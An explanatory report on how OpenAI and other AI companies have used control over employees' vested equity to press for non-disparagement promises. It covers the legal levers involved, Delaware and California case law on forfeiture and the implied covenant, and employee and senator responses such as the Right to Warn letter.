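# Contracts and laws that keep employee equity separate from restrictions on speech

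## How a company can use employees' shares to limit their speech

Employee equity is a stake in a company that staff receive as part of their pay. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, it is often the larger part. Quartz reported that stock-based pay there averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, based on projections OpenAI had shared with investors. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the company largely decides when its employees can sell them. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had used this control to press departing staff into promising never to criticise it. Since then the question has been whether contracts or laws can prevent companies from using earned shares this way.

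### Shares that an employee owns but cannot sell

A company awards equity under an equity plan, which sets the rules for everyone, and a grant agreement, which is the contract that awards one employee a certain number of shares. The employee may get shares outright, options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price), or restricted stock units, which turn into shares once certain conditions are met. In early 2024, OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company structure called Aestas, and the units carried a claim on part of its future profits.

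A grant vests over time, so the employee earns it gradually by staying at the company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) uses the usual four-year schedule. Nothing vests during the first year, a wait known as the cliff. A quarter vests on the first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly parts. Someone with 4,800 units would have earned none after eleven months, 1,200 after twelve, and another 100 each month until the end of the fourth year. Peter Walker explained in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (2025) that OpenAI has since dropped the cliff to compete for researchers.

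Employees who leave a company normally lose any equity that has not yet vested. But Vox wrote that employees tend to assume the company cannot take back vested equity, just as it cannot take back last year's salary.

An employee who owns vested shares may still be unable to sell them. A Google employee can sell on the stock market, but an employee of a private company has to wait for an initial public offering, a sale that the company arranges, or a private buyer whom the company accepts. Even after a public offering, a lockup usually bars insiders from selling for some months. These ordinary rules affected Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, though nobody was punishing him. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he had about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until after the offering and the lockup. Ho thought it plausible that the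 price would fall by half in the meantime.

Company-arranged sales are usually tender offers, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares from many holders at one price. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock this way. According to Fortune (2024), sellers had to have received their units more than two years earlier, could sell at most $10 million each, and had until 24 December to decide. If holders offered more than SoftBank wanted to buy, current employees would have priority over former ones.

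Employees mostly cannot sell their shares privately without the company's approval. OpenAI (2025) warned the public that any transfer of its equity without its written consent is void, and Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gave a similar warning about stock transfers that its board has not approved. Companies have ordinary reasons for such rules. The Aestas agreement, for example, forbade transfers that would take the number of holders above 2,000, force the company to register its interests under US securities law, or change its tax status. A reform that simply abolished the company's control over who holds its shares would face all of these problems.

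### OpenAI's exit papers

Under section 4 of the grant agreement that OpenAI's staff accepted along with their units, a departing employee had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep vested units. The holding company's agreement, which bears the signature of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had a matching rule that without a general release in time, the former employee's units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" and any distributions paid since the departure would have to be returned. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, acknowledged to staff that the provision dated from 2019.

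In a general release, a departing employee ordinarily waives legal claims against the company, such as those over an unpaid bonus or unfair dismissal, often in return for severance pay. The clause in the Aestas agreement described a waiver of that kind, limited to matters up to the date of leaving, but it also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". It listed a few exceptions, such as the employee's right to indemnification, and none concerned speech. Someone who read the clause on joining would have had little reason to expect that they would be asked to promise silence when they left.

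The General Release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees to sign included a non-disparagement clause as well as a waiver. Under the clause, they agreed not to make any disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Defamation law already covers harmful falsehoods, but this clause also applied to true statements, even those based on public information, and it had no end date. It preserved rights that employees cannot legally sign away, and another paragraph allowed them to give information to government agencies. A former employee could therefore talk to a regulator, but had no similar permission to criticise the company in a newspaper.

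Several other terms made the promise stronger:

- The leaver had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to the first Vox report, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Outsiders therefore could not tell a contented former employee from a silenced one.
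- If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the equity along with its legal fees. Signing did not make the units safe, since the leaver could still lose them years later by speaking.
- Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, where the loser would generally pay the winner's lawyers.
- The claims that the leaver gave up included whistleblowing claims and claims under the implied covenant of good faith, a duty that courts read into contracts to limit abuse of discretion.

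In exchange for all this, the document let the departing employee keep units that had already vested and offered no other payment. OpenAI could argue that the units had been conditional from the start, because the grant agreement required employees to sign a release to keep them. That argument supports a plain waiver of claims better than a lifelong ban on criticism, because the clause in the Aestas agreement never mentioned such a ban.

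OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. The grant terms allowed 60 days, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. When one departing employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that they had to sign within the seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, got an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Vox found that most former employees gave in.

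One former employee who resisted and hired a lawyer then received new documents. OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel this person's units, but wrote that anyone who did not sign "will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sales the company might arrange. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* reports that the exit documents also made access to sales depend on compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A former employee excluded from these sales would keep their units but have no way to sell them.

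Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. By refusing, he risked losing equity that he valued at roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald. TIME put the figure at approximately $2 million. In an online discussion started by the forum user simeon_c, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth and that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company. Refusing did not release him from the confidentiality he had promised OpenAI on joining. He later helped organise the "Right to Warn" letter, in which AI company staff appealed for freedom to voice such criticism.

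Vox published its first report on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised the next day, writing that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", that OpenAI had never taken any back, and that he had not known of the provision. On 22 May Vox published the documents, with the signatures of Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the holding company's documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

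On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms in signed agreements, as CNBC reported, and would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. The release did not cover people whose non-disparagement terms were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described it as covering a majority of past employees. As worded, the letter protected the units of people who had refused to sign, including Kokotajlo.

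The letters were a real but partial retreat. As both news organisations reported them, their commitments covered cancellation and the enforcement of old promises. Vox had pointed out the day before the letters went out that OpenAI still had not promised to let people sell their equity regardless of whether they had signed or had criticised the company. OpenAI did not change its rules on tender offers until June.

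### Five levers over vested shares

In the exit papers, OpenAI used two of its powers over former employees' units. The Aestas agreement contained more. Together, these make five powers over shares that a company can use, or threaten to use, against someone who speaks.

1. Cancellation. The company wipes out vested shares and pays nothing, which lawyers call forfeiture. In the Aestas agreement a missing release was enough. There was a second route too: the company could remove a member whose continued membership it judged, in good faith, to be "materially adverse" to its interests, and could then cancel that member's units. It is unclear whether this could reach someone who had already left, because the exit letter had by then turned every leaver into a "Withdrawn Member". A current employee who spoke out would have been more exposed.

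2. Forced repurchase. The company buys the shares back against the holder's will. Leavers became "assignees" under the agreement, with a claim to money but no vote, and the company could redeem an assignee's interest "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for its fair market value in cash. Such wording is a sole-discretion clause: the company need not give a reason. Former employees worried about the price as well, because with each grant they had sent the US tax authority a form putting the units' fair market value at $0. That figure described the units on the day of the grant, and it need not be their value years later. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at $0. Even at a fair price, however, a forced sale takes away all later gains, which in a fast-growing company may be most of the value.

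3. Exclusion from sales. The manager of the holding company, itself an OpenAI entity, chose which unitholders could take part in a tender offer. This was the power behind OpenAI's second threat.

4. Worse terms of sale. The same clause let the manager set the amount, the time and the price. A company can admit a critic to a sale and still impose a lower limit, a later date or a place at the back of the queue, much as OpenAI once gave former employees a lower limit than current ones. This is harder to prove than exclusion, since differences between groups of sellers can have innocent explanations.

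5. Refusal of private transfers. No member could transfer any part of an interest without the company's prior consent, so a holder shut out of the tender offers could not simply look for another buyer.

Lawyers found some of these powers more shocking than others. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI would be "far from the only company" to take a hard line on resale, and that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the repurchase of their equity. The threat to take back vested equity, which OpenAI gave up most clearly in May 2024, was therefore also the hardest to defend. The more ordinary powers can have much the same effect. A company that uses exclusion and refusal of transfers together can truthfully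 say that it has taken nothing away, but the person is left with shares that may be worth millions on paper and nobody to sell them to.

### Why a threat works when nobody carries it out

OpenAI said repeatedly that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, it shows little about whether the threat worked, because a company has little reason to cancel equity when nearly everyone signs and keeps quiet. People deciding whether to speak have to weigh the chance that the company might cancel their equity.

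Illustration (the 5% is an invented figure). A former employee holds vested shares worth $2 million and fears a 5% chance that public criticism will cost her all of them. The expected loss is

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

Speaking now has a price of $100,000, although the company has done nothing and in all likelihood never will.

For most people the true price of this risk would be higher than the expected loss, because losing nearly everything is disproportionately painful. Suppose the $2 million is 85% of her wealth, the minimum share Kokotajlo reported, so she has about $2.35 million in all. Economists often model caution about money by assuming that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. She would then pay about 9% of her wealth, or about $213,000, to eliminate the 5% risk, which is more than twice the expected loss. The exact figure depends on the model, but the conclusion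 that the price exceeds the expected loss depends little on it for anyone whose savings are in one company's shares.

The threat also costs the company nothing as long as people stay silent. Anyone who speaks out bears the whole financial loss, while most of the benefit of a warning about a dangerous product goes to other people.

A remedy has to reduce either the chance of loss that the employee fears or the amount she has at risk. If a promise from the company convinced her that the chance was 1% rather than 5%, her expected loss would fall from $100,000 to $20,000. A promise she did not believe would leave it unchanged, even if the company meant it. Letting her sell three quarters of her shares before she speaks would cut her expected loss to $25,000 even if she still feared a 5% chance, because only $500,000 would remain at risk.

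### Three questions for every design

A rule that only bans companies from cancelling employees' shares would still let them force a repurchase, use both kinds of control over sales, and refuse transfers. When one former OpenAI employee resisted the company's first threat, OpenAI switched to a different method. A rule that blocks only the most notorious method may therefore do little more than change which threat a company makes.

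A company can revise a policy on its own, and a chief executive's statement generally holds only while the executive intends to keep it. Changing a contract normally requires the employee's agreement, unless the contract lets the company amend it alone. Recipients welcomed OpenAI's letters of May 2024, but OpenAI wrote the promise on its own, and a letter leaves the powers in the underlying agreement in place unless the company amends that agreement too.

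Last, a right is of limited use to someone who cannot find out why the company left her out of a sale, who has to argue the point in private arbitration, or who may have to pay the company's lawyers if she loses. Enforcement can also come too late. Holders in the SoftBank offer had until 24 December 2024 to decide whether to sell. If OpenAI had wrongly excluded someone, a ruling a year later might have brought her damages, but the buyer would have gone, and she would have carried the risk of a falling share price all that year.

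## How courts treat a company's discretion over employee shares

If a company used one of these powers against a critic, the outcome would depend mostly on Delaware law, because most of the large AI companies are organised there. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury, often hears disputes over business contracts first, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. The closest decisions concern people who retired, joined a competitor or set one up, so lawyers would have to argue that they also apply to speech.

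### The Booz Allen redemptions

Joseph Nemec retired from the consulting firm Booz Allen in March 2006, after nearly 36 years, owning 76,000 of its shares. Gerd Wittkemper, who had run the European business, retired on the same day and also kept some stock. The firm had paid its officers partly in shares. For two years after retiring, an officer could make the company buy the shares at book value (net assets divided by the number of shares). After that, the company could buy them at book value whenever it liked.

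Their two years ran out at the end of March 2008. By then Booz Allen had agreed a price for selling its government business to the private equity firm Carlyle, and its board knew that the sale would bring stockholders more than $700 a share. In March the chief executive, Ralph Shrader, had told Nemec that letting both men keep their stock until the sale was an "easy moral decision". In April the company bought out the two retirees at about $162.46 a share, and the sale closed on 31 July. The redemption paid Nemec about $12 million for stock that would have brought him about $53 million at $700 a share. Nearly $60 million that the two men would have shared went to the working stockholders, who included the directors.

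In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), three of the five judges held that the retirees had no case even if everything they alleged was true. The retirees' main claim relied on the implied covenant of good faith. The majority reasoned that a court can use the covenant to fill a gap in a contract but not to contradict a right that the contract expressly grants, and the plan expressly granted this right, including its price and timing. The majority also reasoned that the covenant covers only developments the parties could not have anticipated. Partners in a firm that advised on mergers could have anticipated a sale of their own firm, although nobody had considered one when the company adopted the plan. The majority added that if the directors had left the $60 million with the retirees, the working stockholders might have sued the directors.

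Justices Jacobs and Berger dissented and would have let the claim proceed. In their view, a company breaches the covenant if it uses even an express power arbitrarily, which includes harming the other party without serving any legitimate interest of its own. Redeeming early benefited the working stockholders, who were not parties to the plan, but not Booz Allen itself. The dissenters relied on *Dunlap v. State Farm*, a 2005 decision in which the same court allowed a claim against an insurer that insisted on a contractual condition even though waiving it would not have harmed the insurer.

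A critic of a company would do better under the dissent's rule than under the majority's, but perhaps only slightly if the contract resembled OpenAI's. The dissenters accepted in a footnote that a contract can expressly allow a party to act for any reason or none, and cited an earlier case that gave "in their sole discretion" as an example of wording that does so. The redemption clause of OpenAI's holding company had those words.

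The retirees also argued that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty to stockholders. All five judges rejected this because the right to redeem came from the stock plan, not from ordinary share ownership, so the plan alone governed how the company could use it. Employees whose shares carry a contractual repurchase right can expect the same answer if they sue as stockholders.

### When the contract gives the company "sole discretion"

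Booz Allen's stockholders stood to gain a great deal of money from the redemptions. A company that excludes a critic from a sale may gain nothing except punishing the critic, and two decisions from January 2026 give a critic in that position some support for a legal challenge.

In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court described two situations in which the implied covenant applies. The first is a development that the parties could not have foreseen. The second is when a contract gives one side discretion over a central part of the bargain and that side uses it to defeat the bargain's overall purpose. A court may then require that side to act reasonably and in good faith.

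Seventeen days later, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled in *Calumet Capital Partners LLC v. Victory Park Capital Advisors, LLC* (2026), which dealt directly with the words "sole discretion". Calumet arranged loans to law firms that represent plaintiffs. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Interprets LLC Agreement as Not Eliminating Fiduciary Duties* (2026), an investor had bought a 10% stake in the lending business for $5 million and received a two-year right of first offer to fund the loans. Calumet alleged that the investor prolonged negotiations and then refused to fund loans, to weaken Calumet and copy its business. It also alleged that the investor, at least once, rejected a loan and then secretly funded it.

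The judge let the claim proceed. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court held that a party may use its discretion to protect its own interests but not solely to harm the other side, nor to make it give in to unrelated demands. The judge compared the forbidden conduct to that of "a mafia gangster" and thought that a grant of sole discretion gave more reason to apply the covenant.

This resembles OpenAI's second threat, in which the company used its control over tender offers to obtain a promise of silence that the equity documents had never mentioned. But if an employee brought such a claim, the company could answer that criticism lowers the value of everyone's shares, so the demand for silence was related to the equity. It could also give a second reason for excluding the employee, such as a limit on how much the buyer wanted to purchase, and then harm would no longer be its sole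 purpose. The employee would also need evidence of motive. The judge in *Calumet* called the secretly funded loan "crucial" because it allowed an inference about motive, and the OpenAI employee had the threat in writing, but someone quietly left off a list of sellers probably wouldn't have a written threat to show.

The *Calumet* ruling also only allowed the claim to go forward, so nobody had yet proved the allegations. Such claims do sometimes survive. Potter Anderson's *Recent Earnout Decisions by Delaware Courts Provide Implied Covenant Lessons* describes another from February 2026, *Monica v. Delta Data Software*, in which the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a claim by a company's sellers against its buyer.

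The Booz Allen decision remains good law, and the two lines of cases are only roughly consistent. One way to reconcile them is by motive: Booz Allen's directors could point to $60 million for the other stockholders, while Calumet's investor allegedly wanted to cause damage. On that reading, a company acting against a critic takes less legal risk by forcing a repurchase than by excluding her from a tender offer. Buying out anyone before the share price rises makes the remaining holders richer, so the company can always give a court a financial reason. Such a reason is usually harder to find for excluding one person from a tender offer, unless so many people want to sell that excluding her lets others sell more shares.

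Companies can also try to limit the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing through the wording of the contract. Bloomberg Government's *NY, Delaware Contract Provisions Require Close Study to Navigate* (2026) quotes an earlier ruling that the covenant "cannot be eliminated" from a Delaware contract. According to the version of that article on Mondaq, however, the Delaware Supreme Court has hinted that parties who want a narrower covenant should say so in the contract. A clause listing "public statements by the holder" among the grounds for exclusion would leave much less room for a claim than a clause that only grants discretion, because the company would have an express right to exclude the holder on that ground.

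### When the contract says nothing

Many employees will have no clause to argue about. Their documents may not cover whether a former employee can take part in a tender offer, and then the employee has to ask the court to add a term.

Delaware judges rarely use the implied covenant of good faith to add terms to a contract. In *Fortis*, Johnson & Johnson had promised payments to the former owners of Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, if its device passed certain regulatory milestones. The agreement tied the payments to one form of approval. When the US Food and Drug Administration closed that route, the sellers argued that the implied covenant obliged Johnson & Johnson to pursue a harder one. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because the sellers could have foreseen the change and bargained over it. A court will not supply protections that "easily could have been drafted", even against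 a risk that seemed unlikely at the time. For other milestones, the company had expressly promised "commercially reasonable efforts", and that promise did oblige it to take the harder route.

Investors in private companies have also lost implied covenant claims. *Del. Supreme Affirms Two Chancery Court M&A Decisions* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, describes minority members of a company who had a tag-along right, which let them join any sale on the same terms as the majority investors. An amendment removed the right after affiliates of the majority investors had negotiated different terms in a merger. The minority's implied covenant claim failed in both the Delaware Court of Chancery and the Delaware Supreme Court. In the Court of Chancery case *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (2026), early investors challenged a financing that had allegedly wiped out much of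 the value of their preferred stock. *Investors Lose Contract Claims In Del. Over Stock Financing* (Rutz, 2026) reports that they could not use the covenant to add protections to a governance agreement. The judge, J. Travis Laster, had written the *Calumet* opinion three months earlier, so the outcome is unlikely to reflect a general hostility to the covenant.

The emphasis on foresight weakens AI company employees' claims as the abuse becomes better known. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2020 could plausibly argue that nobody would have expected the company to make tender offers depend on silence. That argument is harder for someone who accepts a grant today, because the events of May 2024 made the risk widely known, and a court can more readily answer that the employee should have negotiated for protection. The employee could fairly object that the company may never have offered to negotiate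 its standard form, but judges applying this test have asked what reasonable parties could have anticipated and bargained over.

### Forfeiture for joining a competitor

Some contracts expressly let the company cancel equity because of what the holder does after leaving. The leading Delaware cases involve holders who competed with the company.

Six partners left Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm organised as a limited partnership, in 2010 and 2011. The firm determined that each had competed with it within a year of leaving. Under the partnership agreement, the firm paid part of a departing partner's money in instalments over four years, each due only if the partner had not competed by then. The firm stopped paying, and each of the six lost between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million.

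In *Ainslie v. Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P.* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery treated this arrangement like an ordinary non-compete agreement. Delaware judges enforce non-competes only if they are reasonable in length and geographic area and protect a legitimate interest. The court struck the arrangement down, largely because it lasted four years.

A year later, in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling, reasoning that a condition on payment differs from a promise not to compete. Someone who breaks such a promise can face an injunction and a claim for damages. The partners were free to compete, but the firm owed them nothing further if they did. Courts in many states call this the employee choice doctrine. The employee chooses between the money and the new job, and the court enforces that choice without reviewing whether the terms were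 reasonable. Because the partners could keep working in their profession, the court found the public interest in free competition too weak to override the contract. It also relied on Delaware's limited partnership statute, which favours enforcing partnership agreements as written and permits forfeitures in them. The court left exceptions for "unconscionability, bad faith, or other extraordinary circumstances".

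Some months later, another case showed that the decision also applied to employees who were neither wealthy nor partners. Robert Rutledge managed a plant in Florida for LKQ, a car parts company, and earned a base salary of $109,000 when he resigned in 2021 and joined a competitor. Over the years, his restricted stock units had turned into shares. His stock agreements required him to forfeit those shares, and to hand over the proceeds of any he had sold, if he competed within nine months of leaving. LKQ demanded eight years of proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

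In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court answered a federal appeals court's question about whether the Cantor Fitzgerald rule applied to such a case. It said the rule is not confined to partnerships and applies whether a company withholds money or demands it back. The court left open the possibility that a clawback might last so long and be so ruinous that an unsophisticated person had no real choice, and that a court might then have to review it for reasonableness. As the court described it, the rule applies only to people who leave voluntarily, which would matter to an employee fired for speaking out.

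### Would forfeiture for criticism be treated alike?

Under the Cantor Fitzgerald agreement, a former partner could lose her remaining payments for, among other things, making "any disparaging comments to the media" about the firm, and the managing partner decided in its sole and absolute discretion whether she had done so. The Delaware Supreme Court did not need to rule on that clause because it could decide the case on competition alone. Brad Ainslie, one of the six former partners in the case, refused to sign a release of his claims, so the firm withheld his initial payment. The Court of Chancery sided with the firm on that point, and nobody appealed. A Delaware court has therefore allowed a firm to make a departing partner's money depend on a release of claims, though apparently not on a promise of silence.

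A company would argue that the same reasoning applies directly to criticism, because no court would stop a former employee from criticising it, and she would only give up a benefit she had agreed to hold on that condition. Courts have been suspicious of restraints on trade for centuries, yet the Cantor Fitzgerald partners still lost. A critic could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech as a stronger public policy, since it restrains governments, not private employers. The judges have also warned that courts should not lightly find a public policy that outweighs a contract.

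The main argument on the other side comes from the court's own reasoning. In the competition cases, the public interest seemed weak partly because forfeiture did "not deprive the public of the employee's services". But a threat of forfeiture that silences a critic deprives the public of what the critic would have said. When a broker stays out of the market for a year, customers can go to other brokers, but if the only engineer who knows about a safety failure stays quiet, there may be nobody else to report it. The court has said that contracts that harm the public are void, and a judge could apply that rule to some silence clauses, most easily where a whistleblower law protects the report.

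A narrower argument, which does not depend on public policy, is that the employee choice doctrine assumes the employee knew what the choice was. Cantor Fitzgerald's partners and LKQ's manager had signed documents that named the conduct and the penalty, so it was fair to treat them as having accepted the risk. OpenAI's staff had not accepted any such term about criticism when they received their units.

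How long a condition lasts also matters. The Cantor Fitzgerald condition lasted four years and LKQ's lasted nine months, but the promise of silence that OpenAI sought had no end date. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to make it. This resembles the extreme case that the judges left open, but they had an "unsophisticated party" in mind, and a court may not consider a well-paid researcher who can hire a lawyer unsophisticated.

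There is a good chance that a Delaware court would uphold a clause that clearly stated, when the shares were granted, that an employee would forfeit them for publicly criticizing the company within, for example, two years of leaving, at least if no whistleblower law protected the criticism. OpenAI's legal position was much weaker because it tried to introduce the condition when employees were leaving. This is a problem for reformers, because a company concerned only with enforceability would respond to the events of 2024 by stating its restriction on speech plainly in the grant agreement.

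### Cancelling the shares does not cancel the promises

For about eleven months, Delaware law naturally discouraged companies from making employees forfeit their equity. Alan Doorly had co-founded a fire safety business that North American Fire acquired in 2021. He later received 300,000 units in the parent company in return for accepting restrictions on competing, on soliciting staff and customers, and on using confidential information. In December 2023, the company found that he had set up a rival business, and it dismissed him for cause. The dismissal automatically triggered the forfeiture of all his units, including the vested ones. The company then sued to enforce the restrictions.

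In March 2025 the Court of Chancery dismissed the contract claims. It held that the units were all Doorly had received for his promises, so nothing supported the promises once the company took the units away. Applied to speech, this holding would have given companies a reason to hesitate before cancelling a critic's equity, since doing so might also have released the critic from a non-disparagement clause agreed to in exchange for that equity.

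All five judges of the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 3 February 2026, in *North American Fire Ultimate Holdings, LP v. Doorly*, and sent the case back. Contract law requires each side to give something of value, known as consideration, and courts assess whether it existed when the parties made the contract. The units had value when Doorly signed, so losing them later did not undo the bargain. A company can therefore take back the shares and still hold the former employee to the promises, if those promises are otherwise enforceable.

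The rule may also help employees. If the moment of signing is what counts, a court should ask what a departing OpenAI employee received on the day she signed the exit papers. If she already owned her vested units unconditionally, she received nothing new in exchange for her silence. Whether she owned them unconditionally depends, again, on what she originally agreed to.

### Which law applies

The result may depend on which state's law the contract selects. LKQ put much the same restriction in Rutledge's non-compete agreements, which were governed by Illinois law, and in his stock agreements, which were governed by Delaware law. The federal courts struck down the non-compete agreements as too broad. Schlueter and Donovan report in *Seventh Circuit Rules Forfeiture-for-Competition Clauses Under Delaware Law Enforceable* that, after the Delaware judges answered its question, the federal appeals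 court held the forfeiture clauses in the stock agreements enforceable without a test of reasonableness. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the Illinois Freedom to Work Act subjects forfeiture clauses of this kind to the same reasonableness test as non-competes. Similarly, a Hong Kong court refused to enforce the non-compete in the employment contract of two of the Cantor Fitzgerald partners, but they still lost their deferred payments under Delaware law.

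California matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Its courts have long refused to follow the employee choice doctrine. The Delaware Supreme Court listed two California decisions, *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965) and *Frame v. Merrill Lynch* (1971), among those rejecting the doctrine. In both cases, the courts applied section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which voids most agreements not to compete.

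A contract clause choosing Delaware law does not necessarily prevent California law from applying. Under section 925 of the California Labor Code, an employer may not require someone who lives and works mainly in California to give up the protection of its law as a condition of employment, and the employee can have such a term set aside. But the section does not cover an employee whose own lawyer negotiated the choice of law, and a company may argue that accepting an equity grant was not a condition of employment. It may also argue that rights in a Delaware company's shares are an internal company matter governed by Delaware law, wherever the holder lives.

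Winning that argument only brings the employee under California law, where section 16600 protects the freedom to work but not the freedom to criticise. A researcher who loses shares for joining a competitor has a strong claim under that section, but one who loses them for giving an interview needs a different statute or a better contract.

Courts usually enforce rights written into a contract and seldom add missing ones. This rule cost Nemec more than $40 million, but it can also protect employees. If an employee has a written promise that she may sell in every tender offer on the same terms as other former staff, she would only have to show that the company left her out, whereas without the promise she would have to prove why it did so.

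## Promises in grant agreements and equity plans

From May 2024 onwards, OpenAI gave its staff assurances in a social media post, workplace policies, letters to individuals and, by its own account, the equity documents themselves. The wording was often similar, but a former employee's chances of enforcing an assurance would depend heavily on where it appeared.

### Four places to put a promise

The weakest kind of promise is a public statement. On 18 May 2024, Altman posted a promise not to claw back vested equity from people who declined to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post. Such a post is ordinarily not a contract, because the other side gives nothing in return. But under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied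 on it and was harmed as a result. A former employee who criticised OpenAI because of the post and then lost her units would have a respectable argument. She would have almost no argument if OpenAI instead left her out of a tender offer, because Altman promised only not to take equity back.

A company policy usually has more detail but little more legal force. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI company staff, explains in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. US technology companies' contracts typically preserve management's discretion. A company can also rewrite a policy on its own. In January 2026 OpenAI expanded its whistleblowing policy from three pages to thirteen and at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's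 thirteen recommendations, but later management could cut the policy back.

How much a release letter protects its recipient depends largely on its wording, and OpenAI's letters varied. Recipients compared theirs in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 forum post that the researcher Adam Scholl co-wrote. OpenAI told one recipient that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" and told another that it "is releasing you" from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. A release gives up the company's right to enforce those terms, whereas a statement of intention leaves the right in place and only describes the company's current plans. One recipient, who works at the AI evaluator METR, noted that the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, but OpenAI had sent an email. Another realised that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism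 but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, and did not mention the agreement until the company gave permission.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, doubted that the letters were binding, since recipients had given nothing in return and the sender might have lacked authority. That is probably too pessimistic about the old promises of silence. A company can usually waive a term that exists for its own benefit without receiving anything, and a court would be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone for criticism it had permitted in writing. But a company can sometimes withdraw a waiver that nobody has yet relied on. The objection is also stronger against the statement that OpenAI "will not cancel" units, because that is a new promise about the future.

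Amending the grant agreement or equity plan avoids most of these problems, because it changes the contract that gives the company its power over the equity. Altman wrote on 1 August 2024 that OpenAI had in May "voided" both its non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. If OpenAI properly amended the agreements, holders gained contractual protection against cancellation, but outsiders could not check whether it had. On the same day, the Republican senator Charles Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for the updated agreements, and his spokesperson said the company had not yet supplied documents his staff had requested in July.

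OpenAI also kept its exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements. Courts would most readily enforce these because OpenAI gives something new in return, its own promise not to disparage the departing employee. The exception is partly fair, since someone who negotiated that protection would not want OpenAI to cancel it. But OpenAI could have kept its own promise and released former employees from theirs.

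OpenAI was also inconsistent about whether it made an exception for mutual agreements. NDTV reported that Kwon told senators on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, except for specific mutual ones. A day later, the Press Herald story quoted an OpenAI spokesperson saying it had voided these provisions "for all current and former employees". More than a year later, OpenAI again listed mutual agreements as an exception in its answers for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

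### What employees and senators asked for

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over "risk-related concerns", or retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".

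"Hindering" is well chosen because it covers more than cancelling shares. A company also hinders a benefit when it bars the holder from a sale, gives her lower priority or refuses a private transfer. The principle covers only risk-related speech, so someone who criticised a company's accounts, or its chief executive's honesty, would first have to show that the matter was risk-related. The signatories also did not specify where a company should write the commitment down or what a person could do if the company broke it.

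OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. The statement contained no commitment on vested benefits. The signatories included one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but Google did not respond to press enquiries.

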